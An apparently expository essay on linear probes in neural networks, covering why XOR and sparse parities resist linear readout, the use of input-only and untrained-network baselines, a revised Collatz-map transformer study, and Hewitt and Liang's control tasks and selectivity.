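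If the digit d is instead a single coordinate with a value from 0 to 7, a linear probe can only choose a threshold and which side of it to call odd, but parity changes seven times over that range. The best threshold is right for five of the eight values, for example when the probe calls everything except 0 odd. Logistic regression gets only four right, because replacing d with 7 − d swaps odd and even, and this symmetry puts the fitted boundary at 3.5.

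| Bit of a base-8 digit | One-hot, linear probe | Single number, best threshold | Single number, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest (parity) | 8 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Second | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Third | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The third bit is easy in both formats because it depends only on whether the digit is at least 4. Both formats carry the same information, so the differences come entirely from how they encode it.

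Transformers that read one digit at a time start with something close to the one-hot format, because each symbol has its own vector. Eight random vectors in 256 dimensions are almost certainly linearly independent, so a linear probe can give each symbol any score. This is true before training, which fits the finding by Gomezjurado Gonzalez that an untrained encoder already supports perfect residue probes. Language models that read a whole number as one token have no separate digits to probe.

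### Why a linear probe cannot compute XOR

Suppose w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b is positive exactly when the two bits differ. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) require w1 + b > 0 and w2 + b > 0, which add up to w1 + w2 + 2b > 0. The inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) require b ≤ 0 and w1 + w2 + b ≤ 0, which add up to w1 + w2 + 2b ≤ 0. These two results contradict each other, so no such weights exist. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert made this limit famous in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. Of the sixteen yes-or-no functions of two bits, only this one, XOR, and its opposite cannot be computed this way.

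The same argument rules out a linear probe for the second bit in base 10. On one-hot digits, a linear probe gives each digit a score and adds the scores. The numbers 0 and 12 together contain the same digits in the same positions as 2 and 10, so the two pairs must have equal total scores. But the second bit is 0 for both 0 and 12, and 1 for both 2 and 10, so a correct probe would have to give one pair a positive total and the other a total that is not positive.

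A linear classifier can still get three of the four XOR cases right, for example by computing OR, which is wrong only for (1, 1). Logistic regression does worse on uniform data because neither bit alone predicts the answer, so the loss is lowest when both weights are zero and every predicted probability is 50%. In a finite sample, small chance imbalances determine which side of the boundary each case falls on, so one fit may score 25%, 50% or 75%, with an average of 50%. An XOR probe has to beat 75% before its accuracy shows that the states contain more than the two separate bits.

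The second bit in base 10 is slightly easier than a balanced XOR. Six of the ten last digits (0, 1, 4, 5, 8 and 9) have an even floor(d0/2), and for these the second bit equals the parity of the tens digit. Logistic regression on one-hot digits therefore predicts a 1 with 60% probability when the tens digit is odd and 40% when it is even. The last digit doesn't affect the prediction, because the second bit is 1 as often as 0 for each last digit. The regression's accuracy is 60%, although the best linear classifier would reach 80%.

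| Bit, from the right | Accuracy of logistic regression on one-hot decimal digits |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 60% |
| 3 | 52% |
| 4 | 50.4% |

These figures assume plenty of data, drawn evenly from the integers 0 to 9,999. Probes on the raw digits produce this falling sequence without a network, so finding a similar sequence in a network's hidden states does not by itself show that the network has learned the lowest bit fully and the second one partly.

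### What a random layer adds

Even an untrained nonlinear layer can make XOR linearly readable. The formula for XOR in the previous section used two hidden ReLU neurons, which compute max(0, z). One of them, max(0, x1 + x2 − 1), is the AND of the two bits. A probe that can read both bits and their AND can therefore also read their XOR.

A random layer is unlikely to contain a neuron with exactly these weights, but a probe can combine many neurons that each carry part of the answer. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) proved that this works for all pairs of inputs at once if few inputs are active at a time and the layer is wide enough. They draw the weights from a normal distribution and set the constants to zero. For a given pair, they group the neurons by whether their weights on the two inputs have the same sign, then subtract the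 average output of the opposite-sign neurons from that of the same-sign neurons.

With weights of standard deviation 1 and no other active inputs, both groups average about 0.40 when only one bit is on, so their difference is zero. When both bits are on, the same-sign group averages 0.80 because its two weights add, while the opposite-sign group averages 0.33. The difference is then 0.47, and dividing it by 0.47 gives the AND of the two bits. Other active inputs add noise, which averages out over many neurons. Halving the remaining error takes roughly four times as many neurons.

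One-hot digits suit this result well because a four-digit decimal number switches on only 4 of 40 indicators. The second bit depends only on the last two digits, which have 100 combinations, so a random layer a few hundred neurons wide could plausibly make it readable. However, the theorem does not give a width for a practical network, and it requires more than ordinary linear readability. Hänni and colleagues show that if a linear boundary separates two features only by a tiny margin, their AND may remain unreadable even after another layer. Storing more features than a network has dimensions is called *feature superposition*. A survey of this work, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), stresses that the more efficient constructions for computing ANDs rely on designed weights and readouts.

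Training can also make XOR readable as a by-product. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a one-layer network to compute the AND of every pair of 100 inputs, with three inputs active at a time. Each neuron ended up giving every input one of two weights, typically about 0.1 or −0.25, with no discernible pattern. For any two inputs, this creates four classes of neuron. Class A has the positive weight on both inputs, B1 only on the first, B2 only on the second, and C on neither. Their approximate outputs are:

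| x1, x2 | A | B1 | B2 | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0, 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network reads AND as 4(A + C − B1 − B2). The four columns are linearly independent, so a probe can read any other function of the two inputs from the same neurons. For example, 6.7(B1 + B2) − 13.3C gives XOR. Reading x1 takes smaller weights, 4(A − B2) + 2.7(B1 − C). The squared weights add up to about 267 for XOR and 46 for x1, so an L2 penalty is almost six times as large for XOR. A penalised probe may therefore miss XOR even when the states contain it.

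### Why larger XORs are much harder

Newgas notes that three inputs would create eight classes of neuron, enough for any function of three bits, but that the error grows quickly with the number of inputs. Research on *sparse parity*, the parity of k chosen bits out of n, explains why. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023) compares the task to a light bulb controlled by k of n switches, where flipping any one of them changes the light. The data look like random noise until the learner finds the right switches. According to *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), researchers believe that if the labels contain even a little noise, the number of computational steps must grow like n raised to a power proportional to k.

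A random feature has a similar problem because there are so many possible parities. On uniformly random bits, different parities are uncorrelated, so if a feature's values lie between −1 and 1, its squared correlations with all parities add up to at most 1. With 48 bits, there are 1,128 parities of two bits, 17,296 of three and 1,712,304 of five, so a feature's average squared correlation with a five-bit parity is at most one in 1.7 million.

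Daniely and Malach (2020), in *Learning Parities with Neural Networks*, turned this into a bound on linear classifiers. Take N fixed features with values between −1 and 1, and let B be the largest allowed length of the weight vector. For odd k of at least 3 and at most n/16, the average loss over all choices of k bits on uniform data is at least

1 − √(2N)·B / 2^k

A classifier that always outputs zero has a loss of 1 on this scale. For the bound to reach zero, N must be at least 4^k/(2B²). Each additional bit quadruples the number of features needed for the same B, and ten more bits multiply it by about a million. The bound applies to any features chosen in advance, including the suitably scaled hidden states of an untrained network of any depth. It doesn't cover base 3, where parity depends on every digit rather than a small share of them, but the same difficulty seems likely there. The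 17 hidden units in the previous section could compute parity from a digit sum because they all gave every digit the same weight, and random weights are almost never equal.

Training can overcome this limit by changing the features. Daniely and Malach proved that gradient descent on a two-layer network learns sparse parities if, in half of the examples, the relevant bits are all equal. Each relevant bit then correlates with the parity, so after the first step some neurons have nearly equal weights on the relevant bits and near-zero weights on the others. A linear combination of these neurons computes the parity. *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2022) also finds an exponential gap between fixed and learned features, and stresses that learning depends on this kind of structure in the inputs.

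Intermediate steps can also help. *Learning through Internalization* (Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn sparse parity if it trains first with the intermediate results written out, then with fewer and fewer of them. By the end of training, it computes the parity directly, which is computationally hard to learn from the answers alone.

Some of these limits apply to more than parity. *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* (2019) shows that random features can need exponentially many neurons or exponentially large weights to approximate a single ReLU neuron. So a poor result from an untrained network does not by itself mean that the target is complicated.

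### Do language models represent XORs of arbitrary features?

Rohin Shah had suggested that language models represent XORs of features even when those XORs have no obvious use. Sam Marks tried to disprove this in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (2024). He took statements about the locations of cities, together with their negations, and put "Alice:" in front of half and "Bob:" in front of the rest. He then fitted linear probes to the hidden states of LLaMA-2-13B at the final full stop. The probes read the XOR of "begins with Alice" and "contains the word not" almost perfectly, although this combination has no natural meaning, and Marks concluded that Shah was right.

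To test whether random layers could explain the result, Marks shuffled the model's weights and repeated the experiment. Probes could still read the two basic features, but their accuracy on XOR no longer beat the 75% that a probe can get from OR alone. Some accuracies on the shuffled model fell below 50%, probably because the small dataset made the fitting and test sets depend on each other, so the exact figures may be unreliable. In a reply, another researcher passed random vectors of +1s and −1s through ten untrained ReLU layers. XOR became readable only when the input contained many copies of each feature. Random layers can therefore produce readable XORs, but they don't seem to explain what Marks found in the trained model.

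The finding may not be general. One commenter tried a similar XOR of "Alice" and the sentiment of product reviews on another model and got no more than 75% accuracy, but had low confidence in the result. Another reported that accuracy on the small model Pythia-70m exceeded 75% only at its last layer, at one point in training.

Several explanations remain open. A model might compute many XORs early on in case they are needed later. Two features might also interfere, so that the vector for one shifts slightly whenever the other is present. Newgas proposes that learning any Boolean function of two features tends to make their other Boolean functions readable too. This third explanation seems the most plausible because it explains, without assuming that the model needs the XOR, why shuffling the weights removed the effect. It also fits Marks's observation that the XOR appeared only in directions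 with much less variance than those of the basic features.

A reply to Marks used a theorem by Jürgen Forster to show that no model could represent every XOR of many features. Making all the XORs of n independent features linearly separable takes at least 2^(n/2) dimensions. LLaMA-2-13B's hidden states have 5,120 dimensions, so the model could do this for at most about 24 features. Shah expected XORs of more features to be readable less often, which agrees with the results on sparse parity.

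Marks also pointed out that, in general, a probe for feature a cannot distinguish a from a XOR b if feature b never changes in the fitting data. For example, if a researcher fits a probe for the second bit only to numbers with an even tens digit, the bit is the parity of floor(d0/2), and a probe on one-hot digits reads it perfectly. On numbers with an odd tens digit the rule reverses, and the same probe is wrong every time. A test set drawn from the same restricted range would not reveal the failure.

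### Which targets could show learning

The table ranks targets by how hard they are to read without training the network. It applies to a network that reads one digit per token and a probe that succeeds on new integers from the full range.

| Target, from least to most informative | Examples | What high accuracy could show |
|---|---|---|
| A property of one digit | Parity in any even base; the four lowest bits in base 8 | Only that the digit's identity survives in the hidden states |
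| An XOR across two digits | The second bit in base 10; the third in base 12 | That a nonlinear step combined the digits, though a random layer might do this |
| An XOR across three or four digits | The third and fourth bits in base 10 | Probably learning, if an untrained network of the same size fails |
| A function of every digit | Parity in base 3 or any other odd base | Strong evidence of learning for long numbers, if an untrained network fails |

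The outputs of Charton and Narayanan's base-11 model suggest that a trained network can do what the last row requires. The model was almost always right on inputs ending in 001 or 1011 in binary, which require different numbers of steps. To tell these inputs apart, it had to distinguish n mod 4 = 1 from n mod 4 = 3, which in base 11 depends on the alternating sum of up to twelve digits. If a linear probe found this residue in the model's hidden states, it would be detecting something it could not read directly from the input digits.

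## Comparing trained and untrained networks: the Collatz experiments

In the first version of the Collatz paper, from March 2026, Gomezjurado Gonzalez treated an accurate parity probe as evidence that a network learns arithmetic structure early in training. A revised version from later in 2026 adds comparisons with the raw input and with an untrained network, and no longer draws that conclusion.

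### The first interpretation

Both versions train an encoder-decoder transformer on the one-step Collatz map (n/2 for even n, 3n + 1 for odd n), mostly in base 8. A prediction counts as correct only if every digit is right. Both describe *grokking*, in which a network fits its training examples early but gets new inputs right only much later. In the March version, the parity probe was already 99.7% accurate at step 2,000, when the network was right on 38% of new integers. The network generalised near step 44,000.

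The March version concluded that the encoder learns arithmetic structure long before the decoder can use it, so the long delay lies mainly in the decoder. The pattern looked robust because it appeared in all nine combinations of width and depth that Gomezjurado Gonzalez tried, with probes for n mod 2 and n mod 4 reaching 99% accuracy within the first few thousand steps. Before the revision, the paper also proposed using probe accuracy to decide when to stop training the encoder.

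In the same data, however, the probes were highly accurate at every layer, which is a warning sign. If a network computes a property, a probe should do poorly before the layer that computes it and well afterwards. In a separate decoder-only network, probes for residues and the last digit were at least 95% accurate even at layer 0, where the network has only looked up a starting vector for each digit. That network's final outputs were never correct. The paper describes this as an especially wide gap between knowledge and output, but the same result would be expected if the probes were only recovering information already in the input. That would also explain why the pattern appeared in every architecture.

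Another problem with comparing 99.7% and 38% is that some of the apparent gap comes from the scoring. The probe answers one yes-or-no question, while the decoder has to write up to five correct digits. If errors at different digits were independent, a decoder that got 82% of digits right would produce a fully correct five-digit answer only about 37% of the time.

### What the baselines showed

The revised version fits the probes to two other sets of vectors. The *input-only baseline* uses the one-hot digits of n, with no network. The *untrained-network baseline* uses the hidden states of an encoder with random weights. For n mod 16 in base 8, probes on the one-hot digits, the random encoder and the trained encoder all have an accuracy of 1.000. This is expected from the digit rules, because the last two base-8 digits contain the four lowest bits of n.

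These baselines undermine the argument about timing. A probe can read parity before the first training step, so its accuracy at step 2,000 does not show when the encoder learned anything. The 42,000 steps between that measurement and the network's generalisation are therefore not a delay between learning parity and using it.

The fourth-lowest bit is harder to explain. In the earlier experiments, its probe started at 67.6%, rose to about 96% around step 130,000 and then slowly declined, and a second training seed gave a similar curve. The paper concluded that the encoder learns residues from coarse to fine. But if a random encoder already supports a perfect probe for n mod 16, the fourth bit must be available from the start.

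A likely explanation is that the earlier probes averaged the hidden states over all positions. The fourth bit depends on the second-to-last digit, which is hard to pick out from an average unless the network has marked it. Training may have gradually added such a mark. The rising curve would then reflect how the encoder handles positions, not when it learned a residue.

### A target that training does change

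The leading digit of the output gives a very different result. The revised paper reports these accuracies for linear probes in base 8:

| What the probe reads | Accuracy on the leading output digit | Errors per 1,000 integers |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot input digits | 0.607 | 393 |
| Random encoder | 0.852 | 148 |
| Trained encoder, step 2,000 | 0.939 | 61 |
| Trained encoder, step 160,000 | 0.995 | 5 |

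A linear probe on raw digits cannot be perfect here, because the last digit decides whether the network should halve n or compute 3n + 1, and how that choice changes the leading digit depends on the other digits. Five pairs of integers are enough to prove this. All numbers below are in base 8.

| Input ending in 0 | Output | Input ending in 1 | Output | Change in leading digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
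| 400 | 200 | 401 | 1404 | 2 to 1 |
| 600 | 300 | 601 | 2204 | 3 to 2 |
| 100 | 40 | 101 | 304 | 4 to 3 |
| 140 | 60 | 141 | 444 | 6 to 4 |
| 200 | 100 | 201 | 604 | 1 to 6 |

A linear probe on one-hot digits adds up one contribution per digit, so changing the last digit from 0 to 1 changes the score of answer c by a fixed amount, s_c, whatever the other digits are. In the first row, the winning answer changes from 2 to 1, which requires s_1 > s_2. The other rows require s_2 > s_3, s_3 > s_4, s_4 > s_6 and s_6 > s_1. Together these imply s_1 > s_1, which is impossible, so no linear probe can get all ten inputs right.

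A random encoder does better because even untrained layers combine digits. Some coordinates of its hidden states will respond, at least partly, to combinations such as "the first digit is 4 and the last digit is odd", which a linear probe can then weight separately.

The probe scores 0.607 on the input-only baseline, which tests whether it could succeed without a network, and 0.852 on the untrained-network baseline, which tests whether it could succeed without training. The increase comes from the encoder's architecture, so only improvement beyond 0.852 is evidence of learning.

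Random layers can also make a property harder to read. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes an experiment on how well a linear readout recovers spatial location from a language model's hidden states. The experiment kept the model's trained embeddings but randomised the layers above them 100 times. The random layers made the readout worse than it was from the embeddings alone, lowering R² (the share of variance explained) to about 0.38 at the last layer. The trained layers made it slightly better. A network that passed its embeddings through unchanged would also have beaten the random layers, so researchers need to compare the trained layers with the embeddings to tell whether those layers improved the readout or only avoided damaging it.

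The revised Collatz paper also considers total carry depth, which is roughly the number of nonzero carries when calculating 3n + 1. Like the leading digit, it combines several positions, but it is probably a weaker test in base 8. A digit from 3 to 7 always passes on a nonzero carry, and a 0 or 1 never does. The incoming carry matters only when the digit is 2. A probe on raw digits can therefore estimate the total quite well by counting the digits from 3 to 7.

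The leading-digit results support a modest version of the March conclusion. By step 2,000 the encoder made the leading digit easier to read than a random encoder does, so it had learned something useful before the network generalised. But it was still learning, since the leading-digit probe's error rate fell by a factor of about twelve between steps 2,000 and 160,000. The parity probe could not show this improvement because its accuracy was already almost at its maximum.

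### The inference as a likelihood ratio

How much a probe result should change someone's mind depends on how likely the result would be if training had done nothing. Let "learned" mean that training made the target easier to read. Bayes' rule then gives:

odds after the result = odds before the result × P(result | learned) / P(result | not learned)

The fraction on the right is the *likelihood ratio*. For n mod 16 in base 8, a perfect score is almost certain whether or not training made the residue easier to read, so the ratio is about 1. Someone who gave even odds before seeing the probe's score should still give even odds afterwards. Adding more test integers would only measure the same uninformative score more precisely.

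An accuracy of 0.995 on the leading digit would be surprising if training had done nothing, because the random encoder reached only 0.852. To quantify this, researchers need to know how much the score varies between random encoders. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends building a statistical test from many random initialisations, and uses 100 in its experiments. If the trained network beats all 100, the chance of such a result without learning is at most about 1 in 101. If learning would produce a score that high half the time, the likelihood ratio is at least about 50.

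Even a high ratio supports only the hypothesis used to calculate it. The leading-digit result is good evidence that training made this digit easier to read, but much weaker evidence that the network works through the number digit by digit, because other methods would also make the leading digit readable. Testing whether the probe could have fitted arbitrary labels requires a separate random-label check.

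A ratio of 1 is also no evidence against learning. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) fitted linear probes to a graph transformer trained to generate molecules and to an identical network with random weights. Across 32,054 molecules, the probe scores for the untrained network were within 0.036 of those for the trained one on every property. For drug-likeness the scores were 0.581 and 0.586, a difference well within the variation between random seeds. Only the trained network could generate molecules that scored well on its training objective, so training had clearly changed the network in a way that the probes did not detect.

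### Counting the labels a probe needs

In the revised Collatz paper, Gomezjurado Gonzalez also fits linear classifiers on increasing numbers of labelled integers, because equally accurate probes can need very different amounts of data. For n mod 8, the trained and random encoders need about the same number of labels. For the leading output digit, a few hundred labels are enough on the trained encoder, while the random encoder gives lower accuracy at every number of labels tested.

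This strengthens the case that training changes how well a probe can read the leading digit but not the low-order residues. The trained and untrained encoders both reach 1.000 on n mod 8 with thousands of labels, and the comparison suggests that they don't differ with fifty labels either. This suggests that the perfect scores don't conceal a large benefit from training.

Zhang and Bowman (2018) found a similar pattern in networks trained on language eight years earlier. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, they compared trained LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, with LSTMs that kept their random starting weights. They fitted classifiers to predict each word's part of speech and its CCG supertag, a more detailed category that describes how the word combines with its neighbours.

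| Method | Part of speech | CCG supertag |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent label for each word | 89.9% | 71.6% |
| Untrained LSTM, best layer | 93.8% | 85.4% |
| Trained bidirectional language model, best layer | 96.4% | 92.5% |

The untrained LSTM achieved 60% of the language model's improvement over the word-frequency method on parts of speech, and about two-thirds of it on supertags. Zhang and Bowman suggested that the classifiers were recovering the identities of neighbouring words, which random LSTMs preserve. Lower layers preserved relatively more about nearby words, and upper layers more about distant ones. When the classifiers had less data, accuracy fell much further on the untrained LSTM than on the trained networks.

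This resembles the Collatz result for the leading digit. In both cases the untrained network preserves the information needed, and a classifier with enough labels can learn to combine it. Training makes the useful combinations easier to find. But how much a probe can recover from a random network depends on the target. Neighbouring words only partly determine grammatical categories, so training still improved accuracy, whereas in base 8 the last digit completely determines parity.

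### Reusing a frozen encoder

The strongest evidence that the Collatz encoder learns something comes from the network's outputs. The revised version of the paper freezes an encoder already trained to convergence on a small set of integers, then trains a new decoder on top. It compares this with a new decoder trained on a frozen random encoder and with a whole network trained from scratch, using three data seeds for each.

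With 1,000 training integers, the new decoder reaches about 96% accuracy on the trained encoder but only 27% on the random one. It generalises within a few thousand steps on the trained encoder, but does worse on the random one than a network trained from scratch. Since freezing an encoder does not help by itself, the benefit must come from what the trained encoder learned.

Nobody could have predicted this difference from the residue probes, because n mod 16 is perfectly readable from both encoders. Features that combine several digits, such as those that reveal the leading output digit, are a more plausible source of the benefit. The experiment does not identify exactly which features the decoder uses, and the trained encoder may have learned many that no probe tested.

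With 50,000 training integers, the trained encoder loses its advantage over the random one. Both lead to the same final accuracy, and the network trained from scratch reaches it first. Given enough examples, a decoder can apparently learn the whole task from a random but fixed mixture of the input digits. The trained encoder therefore provides a useful starting point, but extra data can replace it.

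The larger experiment also differs from the smaller one in drawing integers up to 200,000. About five in six of these have six digits in base 8, one more than the encoder had seen in its own training. The network reads the most significant digit first and learns a vector for each position, so the last digit of a six-digit number falls in a position where this encoder had never seen a digit. This probably puts the trained encoder at a disadvantage, so the experiment may understate how useful its features would be on numbers of familiar length.

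All of these runs also used a single learning rate, but a decoder on random features, a decoder on trained features, and a network trained from scratch may each need a different one. Tuning the rate separately for each condition could change the speeds and perhaps narrow the gap between 96% and 27%. It seems unlikely to remove a gap of almost 70 points, but confirming this would require a new experiment.

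An experiment from before the revision also suggests that residue probes are a poor guide to an encoder's usefulness. Gomezjurado Gonzalez trained new decoders on encoders saved at steps 2,000, 10,000, 20,000 and 50,000, and the decoders reached final accuracies of 65% to 80%. Five new decoders on the fully trained encoder averaged 97.8%. Parity probes were near their ceiling throughout. If the decoders trained for similar lengths of time, using these probes to decide when to stop training the encoder would have meant stopping too early. The experiment did not include an untrained encoder (step 0), so it doesn't show how much of the 65% to 80% accuracy required any encoder training.

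The earlier paper's transfer experiment also lacks a comparison with a random encoder. A new decoder trained to find greatest common divisors reached 63.2% on a frozen Collatz encoder, against 73.0% for a whole network trained from scratch with a matching input format. The paper presents this as evidence that Collatz training creates reusable residue features. But a random encoder also contains those residues, so without testing one, the experiment can't show how much the Collatz training helped. In the opposite direction, a Collatz decoder reached only 9.5% on a frozen encoder trained for greatest common divisors. Training an encoder on one task may make it less suitable for another than random weights would be.

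### Why the network was slow to generalise

The revised paper also offers a different explanation for the long delay. In its experiments, networks train on fixed sets of different sizes, with integers drawn from the range up to 200,000. Every base-8 and base-6 network fits its training set within the first 1,500 steps. When the set is large enough, the network reaches 90% accuracy on new integers at about the same time. When it is too small, accuracy rises over tens of thousands of steps or never reaches 90%.

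The networks needed about 6,000 integers to reach 90% in base 8, but only about 400 in base 6. Adding examples removes the delay without any change to the decoder, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the decoder is inherently slow to use information the encoder represents. With a small training set, the network as a whole seems to have too few examples of the rule.

The difference between bases comes from carries. To calculate 3n + 1, a network can start from the last digit, multiply each digit by 3, add the incoming carry and pass on a new carry of 0, 1 or 2. In base 6, the new carry depends only on the current digit, d. The remainder of 3d modulo 6 is 3 when d is odd and 0 when d is even, so adding a carry of at most 2 never reaches the next multiple of 6.

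When a number is tripled in base 8, only the digits 2 and 5 pass on a carry that depends on the one they receive. A 2 becomes 6 and passes on a carry of 1 only if the incoming carry is 2. A 5 becomes 15 and passes on 1 if the incoming carry is 0, and 2 otherwise. The integer 173 is 255 in base 8, so it consists entirely of these digits, and a change at the right-hand end of such a number can affect every digit of the output.

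Gomezjurado Gonzalez predicted before training that bases divisible by 3 would need fewer examples, and they did. By the same reasoning, bases divisible by 5 should be easy if the rule for odd numbers is 5n + 1. The experiments confirmed this, and bases 6 and 12 became about as hard as 8 and 16. This makes it much less likely that the result depends on some unrelated advantage of multiples of 3.

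Errors in base 8 follow a matching pattern. Just below the data threshold, the networks were nearly perfect on even inputs and much less accurate on odd ones, where they made more mistakes as the longest run of carry-sensitive digits grew. In an earlier experiment, a network whose training data had no odd numbers with long carries reached 99.9% accuracy on even inputs but only 38.3% on odd ones.

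These errors suggest that the networks could already detect when to halve a number. They could not reliably handle carries, which a parity probe does not measure. Near-perfect accuracy on even inputs is some behavioural evidence that the output depends on parity.

### Language models before fine-tuning

The earlier paper also tested Pythia, a family of language models trained on ordinary text. It fine-tuned the 160-million-parameter model on base-8 Collatz and fitted probes at the last input digit throughout. Before any fine-tuning, probes on the best layers were at least 98% accurate for n mod 16 and for the output modulo 8, T(n) mod 8. The model's own answers were never correct at this point, but they reached at least 97% accuracy by step 10,000.

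Probes on the larger Pythia-1.4B reached 100% accuracy on both targets before fine-tuning, and the model's output accuracy caught up within about 500 steps. The paper concluded that fine-tuning taught the model to use features that were already present. This differs from the March claim about the small encoder, because a pretrained language model might already have learned useful numerical features from text.

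Although T(n) mod 8 is a property of the output, a probe can obtain it from the last two input digits without calculating T(n). If the last digit is odd, it determines 3n + 1 modulo 8. If the last digit is even, it leaves two possibilities for n/2 modulo 8, which differ by 4, and the parity of the second-to-last digit determines which is correct. An eight-class linear probe can therefore use the last digit to rule out all but one or two classes and, if two remain, use the other digit to choose between them.

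This also explains why the paper's probe for T(n) mod 8 was 75.5% accurate in both models at the starting vectors, before any attention. At this stage, the vector at the last position contains only the last digit. That digit is enough to determine the answer for odd numbers, but it leaves two possible answers for even numbers, so the probe is right about half the time on those. The expected accuracy is therefore (100% + 50%)/2 = 75%.

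The later layers' higher accuracy shows that attention brings information about the second-to-last digit to the last position. This is a real contribution from the network, but a much smaller one than calculating the output. The paper has no untrained baseline for Pythia-1.4B, so it is unclear whether this step required training. An untrained Pythia might do considerably worse than the random Collatz encoder, because Pythia does not add a position vector to each token, and attention with random weights may blend all the earlier digits together, making it hard to single out the second-to-last one.

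Pythia-1.4B's results on four-digit addition should also be compared with an input-only baseline. Before fine-tuning, a probe on the model's hidden states predicted the carry from the units column with 78% to 87% accuracy. That carry is 1 whenever the two units digits sum to at least 10, so a linear probe on the raw decimal digits could predict it perfectly. The model may receive several digits as one token, which makes its input harder to compare with separate digits. Even so, the carry is harder to read from the hidden states than from ordinary decimal notation.

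Researchers have already built untrained baselines for models of this size. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) used sparse autoencoders, which split hidden states into many rarely active features, to test Pythia models with up to about 7 billion parameters. It scored the features by how well a short explanation of each one predicted where its concept appeared in text. The scores for trained and randomised models were much closer to each other than to those of a control designed to score at chance.

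Some of the randomised models had every weight replaced with noise of the same mean and variance, while others kept the trained embeddings. Both versions would be useful for Pythia-1.4B. Randomising every weight would test whether the probes need a trained network at all, and keeping the embeddings would test whether they need trained layers to combine the two digits.

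## Control tasks and selectivity for parity probes

A control task keeps the network and replaces the labels with random ones, unlike an untrained-network baseline, which changes only the network. If a probe fits random labels as well as the real ones, its success on the real ones is weak evidence about the network. The method was designed for words. With integers, a probe can pass the control perfectly even when it uses nothing the network has learned, so researchers have to choose carefully what to randomise.

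### Random labels for words

Part-of-speech tagging sorts words into categories such as singular noun or past-tense verb, 45 of them in the dataset used in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang gave every distinct word one of the 45 tags at random and kept it fixed, so that "dog" might count as a preposition wherever it appeared. A probe can only get such a tag right by recognising the word and recalling its tag from the fitting data. They then defined

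selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On ELMo's first layer, the default linear probe had a selectivity of 26.0 points and the default MLP only 4.5, because the MLP was far better at memorising words. The MLP also made different mistakes from the linear probe, often labelling singular names such as "Environmental Systems Co." as plural. Hewitt and Liang suspected that the MLP detected the final "s" and the proper noun separately and combined them itself, which the linear probe could not do as easily.

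They also probed an untrained LSTM that took ELMo's trained word vectors as input. For the linear probe, the control accuracies in this table can be calculated from the other two columns.

| Hidden states | Linear probe: real tags | Linear probe: random tags | Linear probe: selectivity | MLP: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 | 4.5 |
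| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 | 8.8 |

A part-of-speech probe is barely more accurate on ELMo's second layer than on an untrained network. But it is much worse at identifying individual words from the second layer than from the untrained network, so Hewitt and Liang concluded that it must be using information about parts of speech that ELMo learned in training.

### Random labels for integers

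This control depends on words recurring. A probe can recall the random tag of a test word only if the word also appeared in the fitting data, so if f is the fraction of test words that did,

highest possible control accuracy = f + (1 − f) × chance

In ordinary text, f is close to 1. In a parity experiment that splits the data by integer, f is 0, so even a probe that memorised the random label of every integer in the fitting set would have only chance accuracy on the test integers. Chance is therefore the highest possible control accuracy for any probe on any network.

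Gomezjurado Gonzalez reports that a classifier trained on random labels scored at chance on the one-hot digits, the random encoder and the trained encoder. This was the only possible result if each integer had its own random label. For n mod 16, chance is 1/16 and accuracy on the real target was 1.000 in all three cases, so each has a selectivity of 1 − 1/16, or about 0.94. The raw digits reach this score without any network, so it is not the strong evidence in a probe's favour that it would normally be.

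Selectivity also ranks the Collatz targets misleadingly. The leading digit of the output takes seven values, so chance is at least 1/7, and the fully trained encoder's selectivity on it is at most 0.995 − 0.143 = 0.85. This is lower than its selectivity on n mod 16, even though the leading digit is the target that training made easier to read. Most of the difference comes from the number of classes.

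Random labels for individual integers are still a useful check for mistakes. A test score clearly above chance would suggest that the same integers appear in both halves of the split, or that someone picked the best of many probes by test accuracy. The probe's accuracy on the integers it was fitted to shows how much it can memorise.

Hewitt and Liang's original design suits experiments in which the same numbers appear in both the fitting and test sets, as nearly all the first numbers do in the pairs that Barman and colleagues used. A researcher could assign a random digit to each of the 1,000 possible values and fit the same probe to predict it. Accuracy near 10% would mean that the probe had not memorised values, and that its 99.6% accuracy on the real last digit reflects a general feature. If the control accuracy were high, the 99.6% could reflect either memorised values or a general feature.

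### Random labels for the last digit

For single integers, the researcher can assign random labels to something that recurs, such as the last digit. The following control is an illustration, not a published method. In base 8, the researcher picks four of the eight digit values, labels every integer ending in one of them 1, and labels the rest 0. There are 70 ways to choose four values out of eight, or 35 if swapping the two classes doesn't count as a new labelling. Three of the 35 are parity, the second bit and the third bit. Most of the others, such as {0, 1, 3, 6} against {2, 4, 5, 7}, have no arithmetical meaning. A probe can succeed on all of these labellings, even for new test integers, because their last digits also appear in the training data.

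The selectivity for parity is then its accuracy minus the average accuracy on the other 34 labellings. The result depends on how the hidden states arrange the eight digits. For a least-squares probe and evenly distributed digits, it is:

| How the states store the last digit | Parity | Average of the other 34 | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Three bits, each in its own coordinate | 100% | 76% | 0.24 |
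| Parity only | 100% | 62% | 0.38 |
| One coordinate with values 0 to 7 | 50% | 63% | −0.13 |

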